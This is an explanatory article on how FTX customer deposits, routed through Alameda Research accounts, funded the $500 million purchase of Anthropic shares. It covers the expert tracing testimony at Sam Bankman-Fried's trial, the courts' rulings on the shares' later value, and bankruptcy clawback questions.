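# Alameda Research's Anthropic investment and the FTX customer funds that paid for it

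## FTX, Alameda and the $500 million investment in Anthropic

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, also controlled Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm. Alameda paid $500 million for shares in the artificial intelligence company Anthropic before Anthropic had released Claude, the chatbot it became known for. In November 2022 FTX and Alameda both went bankrupt, and FTX could not repay its customers. At Bankman-Fried's trial, an accounting expert testified that customers' deposits had funded the Anthropic purchase. The administrators of the bankrupt companies later sold the shares for about $1.34 billion. Customers, prosecutors and Bankman-Fried have argued ever since about where the $500 million came from, whether the investment was legitimate, and who should have received the profit.

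### The companies and the people

Bankman-Fried was born in 1992 into a family of Stanford law professors, studied physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and went to work at Jane Street, a quantitative trading firm. He started Alameda in 2017. According to Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), a Chinese retrospective on the Anthropic deal, the same coin often cost more on one market than on another, and Alameda made its first money by buying at the lower price and selling at the higher one.

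FTX followed two years later. Unlike a trading firm, an exchange makes its money from fees. Its customers deposit dollars or cryptocurrency, trade, and expect to be able to withdraw their balance on request. FTX's backers included Sequoia Capital and SoftBank, and its valuation peaked at $32 billion.

In practice the two firms were hard to separate. Caroline Ellison, a former chief executive of Alameda, told the jury that one link between them was FTT, a token that FTX created in 2019 and that gave its holders discounts on trading fees. She testified that Alameda received between 60% and 70% of the first FTT, and that Bankman-Fried told the firm to buy more if the price fell below a dollar. Alameda then used its FTT, along with other tokens that Bankman-Fried had created or promoted, to get loans from outside lenders. In the autumn of 2021 Ellison calculated that Alameda would be worth about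 negative $2.7 billion without these "Sam coins", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2023) reported in *Alameda propped up the price of ‘Sam coin’ FTT*. On paper the coins were worth roughly $10 billion, but Ellison doubted that Alameda could sell them for anything close to that.

Anthropic was much smaller. Former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded it at the beginning of 2021, with Dario Amodei as chief executive. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, lists seven co-founders. It also describes the company as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose (here, developing advanced AI responsibly). Anthropic's early work was research, which it said was aimed at making AI systems easier to steer, more robust and easier to interpret.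 Its results included partly reverse-engineering how small language models compute their output.

Anthropic's first large funding round, the Series A of May 2021, raised $124 million. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the round, and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Huxiu identifies both as well-known investors in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good and gives a lot of weight to catastrophes such as pandemics and runaway AI. Bankman-Fried was the movement's most famous rich supporter.

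Bankman-Fried's interest in Anthropic came "in part" from his connections to Amodei, according to Grigera Naón (2026) in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*. The article cites reporting by *The New York Times* that the two men moved in the same technology circles and shared a worry about the risks of powerful AI. Mutual acquaintances put them in touch soon after Amodei left OpenAI. Bankman-Fried may also have simply hoped to make money.

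### How a customer's dollars reached Alameda

Dollars that customers wired to FTX often went into a bank account belonging to Alameda, though the customers might reasonably have assumed the account was FTX's.

Peter Easton, an accounting professor at the University of Notre Dame, gave the clearest description of the route the money took when he testified for the government on 18 October 2023. He and a team from the consulting firm Brattle had worked through bank statements, FTX's database and blockchain records. *Limited Objection* (Kavuri, Abd-El-Razek and Rabitte, 2024), a filing by FTX customers in the bankruptcy case, attaches the transcript.

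Easton started with a customer who deposits $100. The cash goes into a bank account in the name of Alameda, FTX or North Dimension, an Alameda affiliate. FTX's electronic ledger then records two entries. The customer's balance, which the customer sees on logging in, goes up by $100. A separate bookkeeping account, fiat@ftx.com, goes *down* by $100. ("Fiat" means ordinary government money such as dollars, pounds or yen.) The negative entry marks a debt, because there is $100 more in the bank and $100 more owed to a customer. The total of these debts is the fiat liability, the amount of ordinary currency that FTX's ledger showed as owed to customers.

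A withdrawal reverses the same steps. The problem arises in a third case, when Alameda spends the cash for its own purposes. The table shows this case alongside Easton's two.

| Event | Cash in the bank account | Customer's FTX balance | fiat@ftx.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer deposits $100 | Up $100 | Up $100 | Down $100 (debt added) |
| Customer withdraws $100 | Down $100 | Down $100 | Up $100 (debt cleared) |
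| Alameda spends the $100 | Down $100 | No change | No change |

In the last row, the cash is gone, but the customer still sees a $100 balance and the ledger still lists a $100 debt. The customer sees nothing wrong until enough people ask for their money in the same week.

Easton counted 47 bank accounts that took in customers' money. These can be called customer depository accounts, regardless of whose name they were in. Dollars also reached them indirectly, when customers' stablecoins (tokens designed to stay worth one dollar each) were converted to cash.

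Easton drew the jury a map of the largest accounts, sorted into four groups: the customer depository accounts, Alameda's other accounts, FTX's other accounts, and those of Paper Bird, a company that Bankman-Fried owned. It showed money moving from the depository accounts to Alameda and FTX, and back. Some of the money that outside investors had paid for a share of FTX also ended up at North Dimension, mixed with the deposits.

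This is commingling, which means mixing customers' money with a company's own money in the same accounts. It makes any single payment harder to trace, because the dollars in an account are interchangeable. If an account holds $90 from customers and $10 from elsewhere, and $10 goes out, an investigator cannot tell from the statement alone whose $10 it was. If $50 goes out instead, at least $40 of it must have come from customers. Easton used this kind of arithmetic for several of Alameda's investments.

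Alameda's second way of getting at customers' assets was through the exchange itself. Like any other customer, Alameda had accounts on FTX for trading. An ordinary customer could not withdraw more than their account was worth, but FTX's software had a setting called "allow negative" that let Alameda keep trading and withdrawing even when its accounts fell below zero.

Suppose the exchange holds $100, all of it from one customer, and Alameda's balance is zero. Alameda then withdraws $60, which takes its balance to minus $60. The customer's balance is still $100, but the exchange has only $40 left to cover it. In effect, the customer has lent Alameda $60 without knowing it.

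Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder and former chief technology officer, testified that Alameda had a special line of credit of up to $65 billion. The credit line allowed Alameda to spend $8 billion of customers' funds, according to the news site Forkast.

"Allow negative" governed only what Alameda could do on the exchange. Alameda needed no special software to spend deposits already in its own bank accounts. It could use an ordinary wire transfer, which is how it paid Anthropic.

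### The Series B investment

Anthropic raised $580 million in its second round, the Series B. The company said it would spend the money on large-scale experimental infrastructure for studying and improving the safety of AI models that need a lot of computing power. Alameda's $500 million was about 86% of the round and four times what Anthropic had raised in its Series A. Anthropic had about 40 people at the time, according to Huxiu.

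The nominal buyer was Alameda Research Ventures LLC, a Delaware company through which Alameda held investments. It also put $300 million into K5 Global, a venture capital firm. The company changed its name to Clifton Bay Investments after the bankruptcy, and the *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024) lists it as the seller of the shares. The jury saw a Slack message in which Bankman-Fried wrote about having to wire $500 million to Anthropic and said the money should come from an Alameda Research Ventures bank account. Easton traced the $500 million back to customer depository accounts.

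In return, Alameda received about 44.5 million Series B preferred shares, or roughly 13.56% of Anthropic, according to Huxiu. That is a little over $11 a share and values Anthropic at about $3.7 billion. Alameda's percentage later fell as Anthropic sold new shares to other investors. By February 2024 it was around 8%, according to Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake*.

It is less clear how much influence the shares gave Alameda. Preferred stock usually puts its holders ahead of common stockholders if the company is sold or wound up, but its voting rights, if any, depend on the contract. Once FTX was in trouble, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum thread *If FTX is liquidated who ends up controlling Anthropic* asked whether whoever ended up with the stake would get a seat on the board. Using a press report that valued Anthropic at $4 billion, the same contributor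 estimated that *all* the Series B investors together held about 14%. That is a bit low if Alameda alone had 13.56%, but either way Alameda was a minority shareholder and did not have enough shares to control the company. The 2024 sale agreement required each buyer to accept the same obligations and limitations that had bound Alameda, so any voting restrictions would have passed to the new owners.

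Sources disagree on the date of the investment. Huxiu puts it in October 2021, and Grigera Naón, following the *Times*, puts it in late 2021. Prosecutors gave April 2022, according to Cryptonewz's *Prosecutors Seek to Block SBF from Presenting Current Value*.

These accounts may describe different events. Anthropic publicly announced the Series B in April 2022, but a start-up can agree terms with its main investor, or even receive the money, months before announcing a round. Alameda may therefore have committed to the investment in the autumn of 2021. This seems the more likely explanation, but it is an inference. Easton's spoken testimony about the payment covered the amount and the accounts but not the date, and the date the round formally closed is also uncertain.

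A difference of a few months matters for tracing the money, because investigators look for deposits that came in shortly before a payment went out. The earlier date would also place the purchase in the same season as Ellison's calculation, when Alameda had a negative net worth without its Sam coins and was about to make one of the largest payments in its history.

The investment did very well, which later led to a dispute over whether it could be mentioned at Bankman-Fried's trial. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2023) reported in *Prosecutors don’t want Bankman-Fried’s lawyers mentioning his $500 million investment* that his lawyers wanted to bring it up and prosecutors called it immaterial.

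### Collapse and conviction

FTX collapsed before it could benefit from the investment. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the run exposed an $8 billion shortfall in their accounts. The main FTX companies filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, with further filings on the 14th, and John J. Ray III took charge of the bankrupt companies, which the court papers call the debtors. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts of fraud, conspiracy and money laundering in November 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024. He still says he is innocent, most recently to Fox Business, as Li (2026) reported in *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried insists he's innocent in exclusive prison interview*.

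## Did customers' deposits pay for the shares?

Peter Easton told the jury on 18 October 2023 that customers' deposits paid for the shares. His testimony is the most detailed account of where the $500 million came from, and most of the later argument refers back to it. Easton had earlier worked on cases arising from the Enron, WorldCom and Parmalat accounting scandals. He had billed the government more than $100,000 for this case, and ten to twelve people at Brattle helped him.

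### The $9 billion gap

Easton had to establish whose money it was before he could trace it. Bank statements name the sender of a wire, but one customer might appear as "P. Easton" on one statement and "Mr. Easton" on the next, so his team built a database that matched the variants to each customer. For cryptocurrency, they used blockchains, public ledgers that give every transaction a unique identifier. They used statements from outside lenders to determine what Alameda had borrowed.

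Easton then compared the ordinary currency that FTX owed customers, according to its ledger, with the cash in the accounts that took their deposits. At the end of June 2022 FTX owed $11.3 billion, the highest figure of the whole period, and the accounts held $2.3 billion, so $9 billion was missing. *FTX Failure*, which Easton presented at an accounting conference, includes charts showing that the gap was still $8.2 billion in late October. By then FTX was also short about $10 billion in cryptocurrency, but that matters less here because Alameda paid Anthropic in dollars.

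A gap of this size means that customers' money had gone somewhere, but not that it went to Anthropic. Easton divided the $11.3 billion in a pie chart, with $500 million for Anthropic, $600 million for K5 and $970.7 million in transfers to brokerages. He labelled another $3.1 billion "other" and told the jury he had not had the resources to analyse it. The chart counts each investment at its full price, as if customers had paid for all of it. Alameda could have bought some of the investments with its own money, so the chart needs the payment-by-payment tracing to support it.

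### Working back from a payment

Easton started with a payment and worked back through the bank records to find the money that had funded it. His clearest example was Modulo Capital, a start-up hedge fund in the Bahamas. On the morning of 27 June 2022, an Alameda account sent Modulo one dollar to test the connection. Ten minutes later the account received $50 million from Circle, a company that exchanges stablecoins for dollars, and 31 seconds after that it sent $49,999,999 to Modulo. Easton traced the Circle money to customers' stablecoins.

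Most payments were messier, because customers' money and other money had both come in shortly before. For these Easton went back day by day until he had found enough incoming money to cover the payment. He then split that money into customer funds and "other inflows", his label for anything he had not identified as customers' money. Finally he assumed, in Alameda's favour, that all of the other inflows had gone into the investment:

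*least that customers supplied = payment − other inflows*

In September 2022 Alameda paid $45 million for a stake in SkyBridge Capital, Anthony Scaramucci's investment firm. During the days that Easton examined, $438 million had come in from customers and $18 million from elsewhere. Even if all $18 million went to SkyBridge, the other $27 million came from customers. For the $300 million payment to K5, he found $765 million from customers and $127 million from elsewhere, so at least $173 million of the payment came from customers.

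These figures are minimums, and the true amounts are probably much higher. Customers had supplied about 96% of the incoming money for the SkyBridge payment and 86% for the K5 payment. If each payment drew proportionally on all the incoming money, customers funded about $43 million of the SkyBridge payment and $257 million of the K5 payment.

The same subtraction works for the other payments Easton described, including those to the financial company Dave and the cryptocurrency miner Genesis Digital Assets.

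| Payment | Amount | Other inflows | Least from customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo (last transfer) | $250m | None | $250m |
| Dave | $100m | $2.4m | $97.6m |
| Genesis Digital (larger payment) | $550.9m | $57.4m | $493.5m |
| K5 | $300m | $127m | $173m |
| SkyBridge | $45m | $18m | $27m |
| Genesis Digital (smaller payment) | $100m | $57.5m | $42.5m |
| Nishad Singh's political donation | $1m | About $500m | Nothing provable |

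The method fails in the last row, a $1 million gift to a political group from Singh, FTX's head of engineering. The Alameda accounts that funded it had recently taken in about $1.5 billion from customers and half a billion from other sources, which could have covered the gift hundreds of times over. Easton told the jury that he could not trace the gift directly, and that customers' money was only the more likely source.

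### The Anthropic payment

According to the transcript that Kavuri and colleagues attached to their filing, the prosecutor, Nicolas Roos, showed the jury Bankman-Fried's message about the wire and then Easton's flow chart. Easton described customers' money passing through a series of Alameda's customer depository accounts. From there, $500 million went to another Alameda account, which did not hold customer funds, and then to Anthropic. To anyone who looked only at that last account, Alameda would have appeared to be paying with its own cash.

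Easton did not do the subtraction aloud for Anthropic or give a figure for other inflows, and the transcript does not include the numbers on his chart. DL News' *Alameda, FTX spending spree ‘must have come from customer funds’* lists Anthropic among the investments to which he applied the phrase in its headline. In the transcript, he uses that phrase about K5 and several others, but for Anthropic he describes "a transfer of customer funds". He did not qualify this as he had for SkyBridge and K5, which suggests that the other inflows were small or nonexistent. But when he later went through his pie chart, he grouped Anthropic with investments that he had traced "largely" to customers.

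So the testimony is good evidence that customers' money bought the shares, but somewhat weaker evidence that it bought all of them. How much weaker depends on the missing figure for other inflows. If that figure was $127 million, as it was for K5, customers would still have supplied at least $373 million. Their minimum would fall below half only if more than $250 million had come from elsewhere during the period Easton examined, which for Anthropic was a single day.

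The detail about the single day came out under cross-examination. David Lisner, for the defence, asked why the Anthropic chart had only one date window when other charts had several. Easton answered that one day's incoming money had been enough. (The transcript has him covering "540", presumably $540 million, although the payment was $500 million. Nobody in court asked about the difference.)

### The defence's challenge

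Lisner had a reasonable point about the windows, because an accountant who stops looking back as soon as there is enough money to cover a payment can miss other possible sources. Suppose Alameda puts $100 of its own into an account on Thursday, customers deposit $100 on Friday, and $100 goes out later that day. An accountant who looks only at Friday sees just the customers' money and concludes that they paid for everything. If the accountant starts on Thursday, they also find Alameda's $100, which could have covered the whole payment, so the minimum that must have come from customers drops to zero.

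Lisner asked whether longer or shorter windows would have changed the conclusion about which assets Alameda used. "Absolutely not, and I've checked that out," Easton replied. He agreed that he had not shown the jury those checks. His answer is therefore supported only by his word, though the defence had his working spreadsheets and Lisner did not offer a window that gave a different result for Anthropic.

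Other weak points got less attention. Easton said about another payment that he was using daily data without time stamps. An accountant cannot tell from such data whether a deposit arrived before or after a payment on the same day. Neither lawyer asked how he had treated money already in an account when his window opened. If some of that money was Alameda's own, the subtraction would overstate the minimum that came from customers. But once the accounts held less in total than FTX owed, all the cash in them was needed to repay customers, wherever it had come from.

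Paige Owens, an FBI accountant, faced similar objections that day to her charts of political donations. The Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Paige Owens — Direct/Cross/Redirect* summarises a cross-examination about "last in, first out" tracing, which assumes that the newest money in an account leaves first, and about how the charts could not show where incoming funds came from. Easton's backward search resembles last in, first out tracing, but he had FTX's customer database to identify the senders.

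Lisner argued more broadly that Easton had looked at too little of Alameda. Easton agreed that the firm held assets on other exchanges and had significant venture investments. He had not done a net asset analysis, which would have subtracted Alameda's debts from its assets. He had not analysed FTX's revenue either, and said he had seen no evidence that FTX had any. That answer is hard to reconcile with Singh's admission that he had backdated entries to push FTX's reported revenue for 2021 above $1 billion, since the company must already have been reporting a large figure.

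Alameda also borrowed from outside lenders. This debt peaked at $15.4 billion at the end of November 2021, around the time of the Anthropic purchase if the earlier of the disputed dates is right. At its strongest, the defence's case is that a firm with billions from many sources could have found $500 million elsewhere. If Alameda had wired the money from an account without customer deposits, Anthropic would have received the same sum, and Easton would have had no customer money to trace to the purchase.

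This is a serious argument about whether Alameda could afford the shares, but it has much less bearing on whose money Alameda used. Someone who spends $100 from a friend's wallet has spent the friend's money, even if they have $100 of their own at home. The loans also help the defence less than they seem to, because Alameda had to repay them. Easton calculated that customers' cryptocurrency funded $4.5 billion, or 68%, of Alameda's repayments to its lenders between May and November 2022. Even if Alameda bought some of the Anthropic shares with borrowed money, customers may well have ended up paying for them.

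Lisner had more success challenging Easton's charts of what Alameda owed on the exchange. For 1 April 2022, the chart of Alameda's "allow negative" accounts in four major currencies showed a balance of about minus $7.5 billion. The chart of all its accounts, in all currencies, showed zero, meaning that Alameda's assets on FTX roughly matched its debts there. Easton accepted that his two summaries for that day differed by $7 billion depending on what he included. The date matters because both the defence and the prosecution placed the Anthropic purchase in April 2022, according to Blockworks' *SBF defense petitions court to let them bring up Anthropic investment*.

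That balance would include any hard-to-sell tokens that Alameda kept on the exchange, and by 12 May it had fallen to minus $12.6 billion. Easton also conceded that the broader chart wrongly counted against Alameda deposits that had gone into FTX's own bank accounts. These faults affect his picture of Alameda's total debt but not the bank records for the Anthropic payment.

### What the insiders and Bankman-Fried said

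Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified that it took about $14 billion of customers' assets and later repaid some of them, according to the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Caroline Ellison Testimony & Transcripts*. She said the money supported investments as well as trading, donations and loan repayments. She managed much of the daily business, she testified, but Bankman-Fried directed the significant investments. Blockworks reported that he approved $3 billion of venture investment despite her warning of the financial danger to Alameda.

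Singh told the jury that in September 2022 he learned Alameda had borrowed $13 billion from FTX. He said much of the missing money belonged to customers. He also said he had objected to the firms' spending, though the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Nishad Singh Testimony & Transcripts* notes he accepted that some of it might have had legitimate benefits. Singh and Ellison had both admitted fraud and were testifying under cooperation agreements, which gave them a reason to help the prosecution. Their evidence broadly matches Easton's, but it concerns the overall use of customers' money and does not trace the Anthropic payment.

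FTX users could voluntarily lend to one another through a programme called spot margin, but Easton found that Alameda's borrowing through it in May 2022 fell $10.8 billion short of explaining its negative balance. He said that even borrowing everything available in the programme would not have been enough to explain it. During FTX's collapse, Bankman-Fried asked Can Sun, the company's general counsel, for possible legal justifications for a $7 billion shortfall. According to the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Can Sun Testimony & Transcripts*, Sun considered voluntary lending, dormant accounts and uncertainty over who owned the assets, and thought that none of them fitted the facts.

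Bankman-Fried testified on 27 October, denying fraud but admitting failures of risk management, and said that an $8 billion balance had surprised him (Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive, *Samuel Bankman-Fried — Direct (Part 2)*). Prosecutors had a spreadsheet he prepared in September 2022 that put Alameda's debt to FTX at $5 billion. They called that figure an understatement, Fortune (2023) reported.

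Kavuri and colleagues, the FTX customers, go further and state that Bankman-Fried admitted on 31 October that $500 million of customers' deposits had paid for Anthropic. Their filing cites Easton's evidence on this point by page and line, but cites Bankman-Fried's only by the date and docket number of that day's transcript. They also state that he confirmed the money was "embezzled", an odd word for a defendant who denied fraud throughout. Schwartz (2023), in *Bankman-Fried’s lieutenants say he directed them to commit crimes*, writes that he presented himself that day as a hands-off chief executive.

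He may have agreed that the money came from deposits while insisting that Alameda had borrowed it legitimately. That would fit his defence and still help establish where the money came from. But the lawyers who report the admission were acting for customers with a claim to the shares, and without the exact question and answer, it is safer not to count it as independent evidence.

### Customers as a group and customers one by one

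In June 2023, four months before Easton testified, the debtors had seemingly reached the opposite conclusion. In their second interim report, they found it extremely hard to trace substantial assets to any particular source of money, or to separate the companies' operating funds from customers' deposits. John J. Ray III said this was because the companies had mixed the two since the exchange began (The Block, 2023).

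The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The debtors were trying to sort out a whole bankrupt group, while Easton examined selected payments and left $3.1 billion of the spending unanalysed. He did not need to separate every dollar, because he could count anything doubtful as other inflows and still calculate a minimum. The debtors themselves did not think the investments had been paid for honestly. In a court paper quoted by Kavuri and colleagues, they described their ventures as "all paid for using comingled and misappropriated funds".

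Easton also traced the money to customers as a group, which is much easier than tracing it to any one customer. He said he knew that $292 million that came in before the last Modulo payment was all customers' money, but not "exactly what customer" it had come from.

His subtraction explains why. Suppose $540 million arrives in one day, all from thousands of customers, and $500 million goes out to Anthropic. There are no other inflows, so customers as a group paid the full $500 million. For a single customer who deposited $10,000, however, everyone else's deposits count as other inflows. Those total $539.99 million, more than enough to cover the payment, so the least this customer supplied is zero. The result is the same for everyone who deposited $40 million or less, which put individual customers in a difficult position when some later claimed the shares.

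## Was the investment legitimate?

Easton's tracing showed whose money Alameda spent. It did not settle whether Sam Bankman-Fried had any right to spend it or whether Anthropic did anything wrong by accepting it. Only the first question was for the jury. The answers can differ, because someone can accept stolen money without knowing it was stolen.

### Whether customers had agreed

Some FTX customers agreed to part with their money for a while by opting into margin trading, which involves lending and borrowing on the exchange. Bankman-Fried's lawyers later relied on this, arguing that customers and lenders on such a platform temporarily give up the use of their assets. In *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, the appeals court's opinion, Judge Barrington Parker (2026) called the point irrelevant. No customer, whether or not they had opted into margin trading, had opted into a transfer to Alameda under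 false pretences.

Gary Wang testified that Bankman-Fried publicly assured customers that FTX kept their funds safe and did not "invest client assets". Wang said he understood that using the deposits was wrong because customers had not agreed to it.

Bankman-Fried also wanted to tell the jury that lawyers had helped set up North Dimension, worked on a payment agreement between FTX and Alameda, and drafted FTX's terms of service. Judge Lewis Kaplan first had him testify about this without the jury present. He said he could not recall discussing with the lawyers whether Alameda could spend customers' deposits, and he admitted that they had never told him it could. Kaplan then let him tell the jury only about the lawyers' role in policies on keeping and deleting documents. Approval from a lawyer who knew all the facts would have been evidence of good faith, but Bankman-Fried did not claim to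 have had such approval.

### The dispute over Anthropic's value

In the autumn of 2023, as the trial began, Anthropic was trying to raise money from investors including Amazon and Google at a valuation of $20 billion to $30 billion. Press reports suggested that Alameda's stake might help repay FTX's customers. In a letter to Kaplan on 8 October, *United States v. Samuel Bankman-Fried* (2023), the US government asked him to keep the new valuation from the jury.

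The prosecutors argued that the defence could use the figure only to suggest that victims would get their money back. Kaplan had already ruled in June that an intention to repay was "immaterial as a matter of law". The letter cites earlier cases in which the same appeals court held that a fraud is complete once the money has been taken, and that gaining temporary use of someone's money is enough. It also cites a case for the narrower point that mattered most here, that a thief who expects an investment to do so well that he can repay everyone is still a thief.

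They also warned that start-up valuations are guesses about future growth. Investors had valued FTX at about $32 billion in 2022, and its shares were now worthless. If the defence brought up Anthropic's valuation, the jury would have to sit through a "mini trial" about everything the bankrupt companies owned.

Bankman-Fried's lawyers replied two days later. The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried's lawyers seek to introduce evidence about Anthropic stake* (2023) quotes their complaint that prosecutors had repeatedly brought up Alameda's venture investments and called them "risky" and "losing money". A large gain would rebut that description. The lawyers also wanted to ask Caroline Ellison how venture investors build portfolios in which a few big successes are supposed to make up for many failures. She had already testified about expected value, the average of a bet's possible results weighted by their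 probabilities. The lawyers also said the gain supported Bankman-Fried's good faith.

They had a fair point about the words "losing money". If one side tells jurors that a firm's investments were doing badly, the other side can normally mention the one that had multiplied in value. Their point about recklessness is weaker, because an investment can be reckless and still make money.

Kaplan ruled for the prosecutors on 11 October, after the jury had gone home, according to Blockworks' *Thai sex workers, Chinese bribes, and Signal messages*. He reasoned that the crime charged was misappropriation, so anything after "the minute the misappropriation" happened was irrelevant. The same day he refused to reconsider his ban on evidence about how much money the bankruptcy had recovered, but he let the defence bring up Bankman-Fried's charitable donations.

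Bankman-Fried made a version of the argument to the jury. He testified that he had believed Alameda's assets exceeded its debts by about $10 billion, even after counting the $8 billion it owed FTX, and that customers could therefore be repaid. But he could not support this with Anthropic's price in 2023.

### What a later profit can show

Suppose Alameda takes $100 of a customer's deposit and buys shares that have an even chance of tripling in value or becoming worthless. The shares are worth $150 on average, but FTX owes the customer $100 whatever happens. If the shares triple, Alameda can repay the $100 and keep $200. If they become worthless and Alameda has no other money, the customer loses the $100. On average, Alameda gains $100 and the customer loses $50.

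This is why a profit cannot substitute for consent. People who put money into a venture fund accept that they may lose it because they get a share of any gains. FTX's customers bore the risk of loss without being asked and without being promised a share of the gains. Expected value, which the defence wanted to discuss with Ellison, makes the problem worse, because a bet that is excellent for the person placing it can be terrible for the person whose money is at risk.

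FTX's customers expected to withdraw their money on request, but shares in a private start-up can take months to sell. At the $4 billion valuation reported when FTX collapsed, even an immediate sale would have raised only about $500 million towards the $8 billion shortfall. The $1.34 billion that the shares eventually sold for would have covered about a sixth of the shortfall.

The defence also relied on hindsight, picking Anthropic out of Alameda's investments because it had gone up in value. To judge whether Alameda invested sensibly, the jury would have needed to examine the whole portfolio, including the failures, and what Alameda knew when it bought each stake. Even that much bigger inquiry would not have shown that customers agreed to any of the investments.

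The investment may still be evidence of what Bankman-Fried intended. Someone planning to disappear with stolen money would be unlikely to put $500 million of it into shares that are hard to sell, in the name of a company that investigators could easily link to him. Buying an asset that might hold its value fits better with his claim that he expected to pay customers back. But records from the time of the purchase would be better evidence of his intent than a price from October 2023, which shows at most that his optimism about Anthropic was not absurd.

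If Bankman-Fried used deception to take the money, it made no difference to the fraud charges whether he meant to borrow it or keep it for good, though that could matter morally. Kaplan told the jurors that if Bankman-Fried had intended to deceive victims and deprive them of their money, "even if only for a period of time", an honest belief that they would eventually benefit was no excuse.

Law professors Ian Ayres of Yale and John Donohue of Stanford, where Bankman-Fried's parents also taught, argued that the $8 billion figure measured a temporary shortage of cash and other liquid assets rather than a loss (Ayres and Donohue, 2024). They objected that Kaplan had barred evidence that FTX could cover all its debts, and that no independent party had checked the claim. Their argument is a reasonable response to anyone who told the jury that the money was gone forever, but a much weaker response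 to the charge that Bankman-Fried took it.

### Sentencing and the appeal

Repayment was more likely to matter at sentencing, in March 2024, because federal guidelines take the size of victims' losses into account. Bankman-Fried's lawyers asked for leniency, arguing that the bankruptcy would repay customers in full. Kaplan called this argument "misleading", "logically flawed" and "speculative", ThePrint reported. He put the losses at $8 billion for FTX's customers, $1.7 billion for its shareholders and $1.3 billion for Alameda's lenders.

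Kaplan accepted that some of Alameda's investments had done well and that this was lucky for creditors. According to Molly White, who writes a cryptocurrency newsletter, he did not think it made the crimes less serious. He compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who gambles his loot in Las Vegas and wins. Such a thief, he said, "is not entitled to a discount on the sentence" for using the winnings to repay his victims after he is caught.

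The analogy works well for Anthropic because it includes the defence's best fact, that the bet paid off. Kaplan's point holds even if buying shares in a research company is hardly roulette, because the money belonged to the victims before the bet was placed and they had not agreed to gamble it.

Bankman-Fried appealed in September 2024 with a 102-page brief. His lawyer argued that the jury had seen only "half the picture", according to Reuters' *Sam Bankman-Fried's jury only saw 'half the picture,' lawyer says in appeal* (2024). Courthouse News' *Second Circuit denies Sam Bankman-Fried's bid to overturn FTX crypto fraud conviction* reported that Anthropic featured in the appeal as an investment that had reached a value of $1 billion to $1.4 billion.

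Three judges heard the case on 4 November 2025. White's *No new trial for Sam Bankman-Fried* quotes one of them, Maria Araújo Kahn, telling the defence that the alleged lies related "not to solvency, but liquidity", meaning the ability to pay now rather than eventually. Customers had been told that their money was safe and available, and if that was false, the value of Alameda's other assets did not make it true.

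The court upheld the conviction, the sentence and the forfeiture order on 12 June 2026. The Supreme Court had already made the defence's position harder in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a case about a contractor who won public painting work by lying about its use of a disadvantaged business as a supplier. The justices held that someone who uses an important lie to get a victim to hand over money commits fraud, even without meaning to leave the victim worse off.

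Parker applied this to the evidence about Anthropic and the other investments. He wrote that whether they later rose in value was irrelevant to whether Bankman-Fried had committed fraud, and that evidence about it would have been as misleading as evidence that Bankman-Fried meant to repay. Parker also agreed with Kaplan that the fraud on customers happened as soon as their money went to Alameda, so by their account it was complete before Anthropic received anything.

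The appeals court upheld the exclusion of evidence about Anthropic's value, but it did not decide whether prosecutors had gone beyond Kaplan's rulings in what they said about losses. Bankman-Fried complained that they had told the jury the money was permanently lost while he could not present evidence to the contrary. Parker assumed for the sake of argument that prosecutors had gone beyond the rulings, and found that a few isolated statements would not have changed the verdict because the other evidence was overwhelming.

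The repayment argument also failed against the forfeiture order. Kaplan had ordered Bankman-Fried to forfeit $11.02 billion, and the defence called this excessive because most victims would get their money back. Parker acknowledged that many might, but wrote that Congress had tied forfeiture to what a criminal gains.

While the appeal was pending, Bankman-Fried had also asked for a new trial, in a motion he filed without a lawyer in February 2026. It relied on three witnesses who he said could now give the true account. Kaplan denied the motion on 28 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026). He found that none of the witnesses was new, and that Bankman-Fried had conceded before trial that essentially the same facts were "irrelevant, speculative, and unduly prejudicial". That concession weakens the complaint that the jury heard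 an incomplete account, although his lawyers did fight to introduce evidence of Anthropic's value once the trial was under way.

Bankman-Fried then petitioned the Supreme Court, and the petition was still pending on 23 October 2026, according to YesPress' *Sam Bankman-Fried and the price of being believed* (2026). In a *New York Times* interview published that November, he criticised the bankruptcy administrators and expressed frustration that they had sold the Anthropic shares, Grigera Naón wrote. His complaint about the sale does not explain what right he had to buy the shares with customers' money.

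### Anthropic's side of the deal

Anthropic was not on trial. In their letter about its valuation, prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing the $500 million and treated Anthropic simply as the company he had invested it in. But US bankruptcy law can require even an innocent recipient to return money.

Under section 548 of the US Bankruptcy Code, the people running a bankrupt company can ask a court to undo payments it made in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy. They can do this if the company meant to cheat its creditors, or if it was insolvent and got much less than fair value in return. Section 550 then lets them recover the property, or its value, from the recipient. Both disputed dates for the Anthropic payment, autumn 2021 and April 2022, fall within the two years.

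The relevant intent is the payer's, so Anthropic's innocence alone would not have blocked a claim. Its defence would have been section 548(c), which protects a recipient that acted in good faith, up to the value of what it gave in exchange. Courts generally ask whether the recipient knew about the fraud or ignored warning signs that would have led a reasonable person to investigate.

Anthropic clearly gave something of value, its preferred shares. Other investors put $80 million into the same round, and if they paid the same price per share, that is some evidence the price was fair. Good faith depends on what Anthropic's managers knew at the time, which is harder for outsiders to judge. Easton's evidence helps them slightly, because the wire came from an account that did not hold customer funds.

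The debtors also had a financial reason to leave the deal alone. They later sold the Anthropic shares for $1.34 billion. If they had undone the purchase, they could have expected to get back about the $500 million that Alameda had paid, and Anthropic could have asked for its shares in return. That would have left the debtors about $840 million worse off.

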